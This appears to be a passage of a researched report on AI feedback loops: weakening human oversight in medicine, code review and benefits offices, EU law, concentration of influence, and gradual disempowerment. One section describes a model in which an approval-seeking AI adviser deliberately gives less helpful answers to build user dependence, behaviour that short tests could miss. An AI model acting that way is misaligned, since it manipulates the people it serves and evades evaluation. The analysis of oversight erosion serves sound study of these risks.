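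The limit restricts productive researchers more if they work alone, because they have no co-authors to share it with. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit too, and that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have. In her view, someone who uses AI and automated laboratories can legitimately produce results much faster than before. Her post is an example of AI-assisted writing, since she had Claude organise her complaints into a draft, which she then revised.

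The cap is negative feedback, and it gives prolific authors a reason to choose their best work or combine several thin papers into one. But it does not change what universities and funders reward. If they keep counting papers, researchers will still want to publish as many as they can, and some of the papers above the cap may move to other sites and journals.

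## Does human oversight weaken with use?

arXiv's moderators check papers that AI may have written. In many other workplaces, people check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. A doctor looks at the spot that the software has marked, or a programmer reads the code that it has written. Such checks are negative feedback, because they catch errors before they spread. But people may check less carefully the longer a system works well.

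### How a good record can weaken a check

Suppose an office uses AI to decide 1,000 benefit claims a month, and the system gets 50 of them wrong. At first, staff check every claim and catch 80% of the errors, so they record 40. After a year of mostly correct decisions, they check only half of the claims, read them less carefully, and catch 60% of the errors in that half, so they record 15. The system still makes 50 errors a month, but its recorded error rate has dropped from 4% to 1.5%, while the number of errors that reach claimants has risen from 10 to 35. A manager who sees only the records may conclude that the system has improved and that the office needs fewer checkers.

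The staff in this example check fewer claims and miss more errors in the claims they do check. The missed errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or from deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. Staff cuts make both problems harder to reverse, because the people who leave may be the only ones who could do the work without the system.

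*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a trap for whole institutions. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save time, it loses some of its capacity to judge, which makes the next bypass look even more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation of future governments, it takes 15 to 20 years for this capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions.

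However, people do not always check AI systems less as they use them more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to decades of automation research in which some people relied on machines too much, while others used them too little or stopped using them after seeing a mistake. A single error can make people careful again, but only if someone notices it.

### A model of growing reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance can grow between one person and an AI system that can only give advice. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's decisions that follow the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to this equation:

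ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance. Because η acts only on the share of decisions the person still makes independently, 1 − ε(t), growth slows as reliance rises.

Suppose η is 0.10, δ is 0.02, and the person starts with no reliance. Reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.188 after two and 0.265 after three. It reaches about 0.60 after ten rounds and settles at η/(η + δ), or about 0.83. In the terms used earlier for amplification, the push is 0.10 a round and the gain is 0.88, so the total approaches 0.10/(1 − 0.88), which is the same value.

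In this example, reliance fades much more slowly than it grows. If the adviser stopped building reliance after ten rounds, reliance would take another 34 rounds to fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places and has only lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

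### Why the sixteenth round matters

An adviser that earns approval may have a reason to build reliance deliberately. In the model, people who rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly than others do. Each round, the adviser chooses between the most helpful answer and a slightly less useful one that encourages dependence. The less useful answer earns less approval now but can lead to more later.

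In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 units. If the person starts with no reliance, the message raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round of the session. Reliance does not fade during the session, and the adviser gives each round's approval 5% less weight than the previous round's.

In a fifteen-round session, a reliance-building message sent in the first round can bring benefits in the 14 later rounds. With the 5% discount, those benefits total about 0.097, slightly less than the loss from sending the message. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, slightly more than the loss. The best strategy for winning approval therefore builds reliance in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one.

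The exact threshold depends on how much reliance each message builds. If each built twice as much, the switch would come at seven rounds. The effect just past the threshold is tiny. In a sixteen-round session, the adviser gains from building dependence only with its first message, and reliance reaches just 1%. If the relationship had no end, the same adviser would send 64 dependence-building messages and raise reliance to about 47%.

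More generally, the same system with the same reward can behave differently in a long relationship than in a short one, so a test with short conversations could miss the difference. The result assumes an adviser that plans ahead perfectly, which a chatbot trained on ratings of single replies may not do. Still, developers who keep whichever version people use most could select for the same behaviour, as with recommender systems.

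### What caps and memory resets achieve

In Oberman's model, users' reliance on an AI system can grow even while every individual message still passes testing. A developer could find at launch that users rarely follow the system blindly, but that result wouldn't guarantee the same of later use. This matters for advice-only systems because a common argument for their safety is that people can ignore any single answer.

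A cap is a fixed limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change. An organisation might impose one by requiring staff to make a certain share of decisions without the system. The cap limits how much control a person can lose from that point on, but Oberman's general guarantee is weak because, with the 5% discount, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

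A cap also cannot undo past decisions. Suppose an adviser keeps recommending a harmful and irreversible step, such as signing away a house, and the person follows its advice in only 4% of rounds. After 50 rounds, there is an 87% chance that the person has taken the step.

A memory reset returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds. If that level is zero and the session is short enough, as with fifteen rounds in the example, the adviser no longer gains from building reliance. But users still remember earlier sessions after a chatbot's memory is cleared. Someone who trusted it yesterday may start today's session with the same trust, and a reset does not limit the influence this gives the chatbot. Caps and resets also limit good advice and remove useful continuity.

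The model leaves out several things that could matter as much as reliance. It assumes that people's goals and unaided ability do not change, which rules out deskilling. It also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan, such as a driver who is told to make an unexpected turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. A single number cannot represent someone who trusts a chatbot on spelling but not on medicine. The most important omission for judging oversight is whether the advice is correct.

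### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software was active only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unassisted work before and after its introduction.

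In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies, a fall of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed that winter, such as workload, could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to treat patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the comparison, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou's review for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the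 bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Colonoscopies with AI during the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unassisted rate, though not significantly. Other trials have found that AI raises detection, so the doctors may have lost skill and the software may have made up for only part of the loss. Alternatively, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths of most concern) per colonoscopy did not change.

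A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The two studies' rates in the table are not directly comparable because the Norwegian trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

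| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' final rate was about the same as at the start. AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

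The timing also differed. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian trial measured unassisted work after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

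If deskilling occurs, it could make AI look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues point out that within the second period, AI appeared to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors' rate had been 28.4% before they had the software. Randomised trials could exaggerate the benefit in the same way if doctors in the comparison group use AI on other days. Zhou cautions that we can't know whether this happened without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

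### Code review when AI writes the code

Software companies have better records of how oversight changes, because their systems log who reviewed each proposed change to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI.

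Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combined with the growth in changes, the drop in human review implies that roughly nine times as many changes went ahead or closed without any human review.

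The remaining human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of changes that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near 50%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

However, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people would have caught, in which case the company had replaced some human oversight without losing much protection. But a reversal requires someone to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change, so these figures might miss subtle flaws. Code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and the reversal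 rate does not measure any loss of that knowledge.

Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little previous responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When neither group used AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

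*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

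But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. Counting only whether someone reviewed a change would therefore miss much of the decline in attention. The fall in comments on the other changes might mean that reviewers were overloaded, although some of those changes may have included AI-written code that the detection methods missed.

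In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Between 13% and 23% had AI write review comments without a person involved. The interviews suggest that growing review volume pushes people to use AI for reviewing, but the survey does not show that this solves the problem.

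### Letting software agents act without approval

Software agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, raise the same problem. Many ask the user to approve each step before taking it. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which includes data on users of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

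Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be better oversight than clicking "yes" dozens of times an hour, if they interrupt the right actions. The data do not show how many harmful actions users missed. People who continue for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, so the difference between the groups does not prove that individuals changed.

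### Justified trust and lost control

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better system. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a code change, and an error that gets through takes two hours to fix. If one change in ten contains an error, a careful reviewer spends 50 minutes per error found to save two hours of fixing. If only one in a hundred does, the reviewer spends more than eight hours to save the same two. Checking every change would then waste time, unless a rare error could do far more damage, such as deleting a customer database.

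Trust in a system is justified when there is good evidence that it is reliable enough for the stakes. That evidence can't come from a check that has weakened. In the benefits office, the falling number of recorded errors was no reason to trust the system more, because staff were finding a smaller share of its mistakes.

People can also lose control of a system that works well. Oberman considers an adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. A person who follows it 80% of the time loses nothing in practice, but would have little protection if the advice turned bad. Control depends on whether people would notice the system getting worse and would then have the skill, staff and authority to overrule it or work without it.

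A high rate of agreement between a doctor and the software does not show whether the doctor is still checking. The doctor may agree in 95% of cases because the software is right that often, or because the doctor has stopped looking. The cases in which the software is wrong are more informative, but when checking is weak, those errors go unrecorded.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A person can also be present at every stage of a decision and have little real control over it. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Parents often had to repay a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, for a minor mistake such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

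The tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had selected them. They could not judge whether the high score was justified, although they could still search the file for mistakes.

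An official who found a small mistake had little room for leniency, because the tax administration read the law as requiring full repayment. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. The parliamentary committee's report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and found that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law. In 2017, a legal adviser at the tax administration had warned in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice.

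Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that a human check is meaningful only if the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. The Dutch officials lacked information about the risk score, and the prevailing reading of the law gave them little authority to prevent a disproportionate penalty. Another official under the same constraints would have made little difference.

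The affair is weaker evidence that oversight declines with use. Harsh rules and human-led investigations caused much of the harm, including some of the worst cases, and the inquiries did not establish that officials had once checked the model's selections well and later grew careless.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

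- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

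High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general coding assistant would not normally count. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

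Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the score.

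Article 14 does not set a minimum time for each review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must be able to catch. Its effect on a busy office will depend on what regulators and courts accept as effective oversight.

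## Does influence become concentrated?

When an office can no longer overrule its software, it loses control of some of its decisions, and the company that supplies and updates the software may gain that control. One claim is that influence passes in this way to the few companies or governments that run AI systems. A more radical claim is that everyone loses influence, including the people who own the systems. The two claims need separate evidence. A chief executive who uses a chatbot to steer millions of customers would be an example of the first, and one who can't overrule the company's own AI system without harming the business would be an example of the second.

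### How a lead can feed on itself

A company whose chatbot has more users collects more conversations and ratings and earns more from subscriptions. It uses the data to improve the chatbot and the money to buy computing power and hire researchers. If the chatbot gets better as a result, it attracts more users.

How much a feedback loop increases a company's lead depends on the loop's gain, which is the size of each round of growth relative to the one before. Suppose a company attracts 10% more users, and the extra data and revenue improve its product enough to attract another 4%. The gain is 0.4, which is below 1, so each round is smaller than the last and the original 10% advantage levels off at about 17%.

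Several things limit the advantage a leading AI company gets from having more users. The millionth rating of a holiday plan improves a model less than the thousandth did. Rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff and train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives. Customers can also try another chatbot in minutes, although switching gets harder once an assistant has learned their preferences and projects.

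A company can also create a feedback loop without any users, by using its best model to build the next one. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, in large part because AI sped up the company's own development. This could strengthen the loop considerably. But Anthropic's rivals have similar tools, so a faster pace at one company doesn't show that it is pulling away from the others.

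### Performative power

Market share is a poor guide to how much a company influences its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a more direct measure in *Performative Power* (2022), which they define as a firm's ability to change what people do through its algorithm. To calculate it, researchers choose a group of users, a way to measure changes in their behaviour, and a set of actions the firm could take. The firm's performative power P is then

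P = max over actions a of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))]

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_a(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action a. P is the average distance between z(u) and z_a(u) across all users, for the action a that makes this average largest.

Suppose 1,000 people use a shopping assistant, and listing a different brand first would make 300 of them buy something else. If each changed purchase counts as 1, the assistant's performative power is at least 0.3. It could be higher, because another change might affect more people.

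A firm with little performative power can only try to predict what people will do, while one with a lot can also profit by steering them, as with the overconfident forecast in the earlier coin example. In the models that Hardt and his co-authors analyse, a monopoly has the most performative power, and firms have less when users have good alternatives.

Performative power is defined as the largest effect a firm could have, so an experiment that tests one action gives only a minimum for it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, for example, X's performative power over the users who switched to its algorithmic feed was at least about 0.12 standard deviations on the index of political opinions. A firm can have this power without having used it or intending to use it.

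### The race in late 2026

Rival AI companies have been catching up with the leader quickly, which would be hard if a company's lead strongly reinforced itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of its index on 28 October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

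This is evidence against a runaway lead for any one company, but not against influence becoming concentrated in a small group of companies. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are very well funded, and a newcomer would struggle to match their spending. A ranking of models also doesn't show which company has the most users or the most influence over them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a stronger check on the group as a whole. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months. In early December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A customer who can easily switch to a slightly weaker model is harder to overcharge or steer. However, if AI progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in ability. If the pace doubled, a model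 six months behind would be as far behind as a model a year behind is now.

### Spending profits on politics

A company can also protect its lead by influencing the rules. It spends part of its profits helping friendly politicians or opposing unfriendly ones, the politicians pass laws that suit it, and the laws raise its profits.

In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main AI super PAC networks in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg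 Brockman, together with his wife. Anthropic is a major backer of the other network, Public First, which favours tougher safeguards.

The AI industry was funding both sides of the dispute over regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million spent by groups that wanted tighter control of AI and $27.9 million by groups that wanted less regulation. Anthropic supports stricter rules, but it is also an AI company paying to shape the laws it will have to follow, so the concern about concentrated influence remains. Leading the Future's side, which wants less regulation, argues that regulation entrenches the companies that are already ahead.

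Leading the Future did badly. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network entered, and it lost all three. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive.

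The network had done better in June, when it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

These results are weak evidence about what the money achieved, because the Democrats won November's elections in a landslide, flipping more than 40 House seats. The Public First network backed candidates from both parties for the same reasons, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Party seems to have mattered much more than AI money on either side.

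Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spreads small sums across races its candidates are already expected to win. In 2026 its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

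A campaign group can have influence without winning elections. A lawmaker might drop a bill to avoid a multimillion-dollar attack, and the election results wouldn't show it. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from this fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of AI industry money after November, and he thinks a strong AI law is now much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. The midterms therefore reduced the influence of campaign spending on rules but didn't end it, and companies can still lobby lawmakers directly.

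### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Even if no company wins the race, people in general could lose influence to the AI systems that all the companies use. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for this. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, theirs involves no sudden takeover. Their argument has six premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

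1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people's preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
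5. The three affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kulveit and colleagues think unintended influence matters more than the elections and boycotts we tend to notice, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

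#### Economy

Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people earn that money by working. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do most of the work, most wages will disappear, and unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, producers will have less reason to make what people want.

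The number of human translators could start to fall before AI is ready to replace them. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators. Employers will then have fewer translators to hire and will turn to AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's spending falls from 70% to 14% of the economy while the economy grows tenfold. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share of economic influence has fallen by four fifths. That would be relative disempowerment, and many people might not object to it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

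#### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a belief can become. If AI systems create ideas, pass them on and choose which ones to repeat, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human believers.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles entered later training data. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This comes close to a complete feedback loop, although the ease of imitation doesn't by itself prove that the posts and articles caused it. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small.

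#### State

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff offices and mostly obey the law. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to follow orders. If AI companies supply most of the tax revenue and machines do the policing and administration, a government can ignore its citizens, and protest becomes much less effective.

The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or other sources that don't depend on its people's work. Such governments are often less responsive to their citizens. The parallel only partly supports the argument, because Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. It had established democratic institutions before it found oil, and such institutions might also protect democracies that grow rich from AI.

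### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between the economy, culture and the state through the same connections that we usually expect to keep them in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

A remedy in one area can also create dependence in another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money and have less leverage if it ignored them. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains more control over what they see.

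Influence can become concentrated without a plot by AI systems or their makers. Some people might also hand over control on purpose. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will.

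The argument combines things that have already happened with much larger changes that have not.

| Area | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies use AI for work such as programming and screening job applicants | AI does most work, and production no longer follows what people want |
| Culture | AI writes part of the web, and some of its favourite words have spread into speech | AI systems create, spread and select most ideas, including harmful ones |
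| State | Officials have used risk models to choose whom to investigate | Governments no longer need their citizens' taxes, work or cooperation |
| Links between them | Companies use profits to influence laws and opinion | Losses in each area speed up losses in the others until people can't recover |

Each observation fits the argument, but also fits a future in which people adapt and keep control. The long stability of labour's share of income is also ambiguous. It shows that earlier waves of automation did not push people out of the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI will differ because it could replace human thinking in general, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic and left people to decide what to calculate. Whether it does depends on what future AI systems can do and how widely people choose to use them.

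### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for a one-sided use of feedback. He says that in their scenarios feedback only makes the risks worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks three things are missing.

One feedback mechanism is reinterpretation, in which people respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are mistaken. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, the political reaction will follow whether or not AI was the cause.

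Workers can also organise to resist new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks this may help them organise. He imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost out.

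Finally, he expects several different paths rather than one worldwide decline, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate.

All this could begin long before AI can replace most people. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. A forecast of disempowerment could then be a self-defeating performative prediction, if people believe it and act in time to prevent disempowerment.

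He slightly overstates the case when he says the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain how AI-assisted policing could defeat them. But he is right that both papers say little about how strong the opposition might be, and its strength determines whether the loop's gain is above or below 1.

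The midterms, held about three months after his paper, offer some evidence. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results are a better sign of opposition to the industry than the candidates' results because people did not have to choose a party. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than three quarters of respondents had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. If that happens, the growth of AI will have provoked a reaction that slows it.

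But people who vote against a data centre may be objecting to noise or electricity prices rather than to replacing workers. They may still use a chatbot every day, and the company can build somewhere else. Resistance can also fail or backfire. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had little lasting impact, that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest begins.

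### Does competition punish those who resist?

Kulveit and colleagues' paper predates this critique but contains a reply to it. They argue that companies that insist on careful human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and countries that hold AI back will fall behind countries that don't. Those that resist would then be displaced, and the trend would continue. Rules have a similar problem, because the more a rule reduces profits, the more companies gain by getting around it.

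The reply is most convincing where nobody can impose the same rule on all competitors. If human review adds 5% to an insurer's costs, an insurer that reviews decisions voluntarily may lose customers to cheaper rivals. If the law requires every insurer in the country to review them, prices rise, but no insurer falls behind the others. Governments have used this approach for child labour and factory safety, and they can apply it to foreign companies that want to sell in their markets, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

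Between countries, much depends on how much growth a cautious country gives up. If a country that gives AI free rein outgrows a cautious one by 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double its relative size. At 10% a year it takes just over seven. Decades would leave time to negotiate a treaty or learn from the other country's mistakes, but a few years might not. Military competition is a harder problem, because a government may be unwilling to risk even a short period of weakness.

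The reply also depends on the countries that give AI free rein remaining stable enough to win. If mass unemployment there leads to strikes or revolt, as Jedlička expects, the cautious countries could end up ahead. Competition therefore puts those who resist at a disadvantage, especially a single company or a country in an arms race, but resistance can still work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI's influence, although they expect these to be mostly stopgaps and to depend on international coordination.

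### How experts rate the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and could then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

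Two of the five risks they rated most severe relate directly to the concentration of influence. "Power centralization" covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups and unfair distribution of the benefits. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
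|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 17% | 7% |

When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The experts appear to think that practical measures would reduce the risk from a race more than the risk of power centralization. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall, but these two risks started at about the same level, so that can't explain the difference. The difference could still be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12% to 25%, and the experts who rated one risk may not have rated the other.

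The 18% refers to catastrophe as this study defines it, which could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to democracy or rights on a civilisational scale. A financial loss of that size would leave most people's influence intact, so the 18% is not the probability that humanity loses control of its future. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may be more worried than average. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

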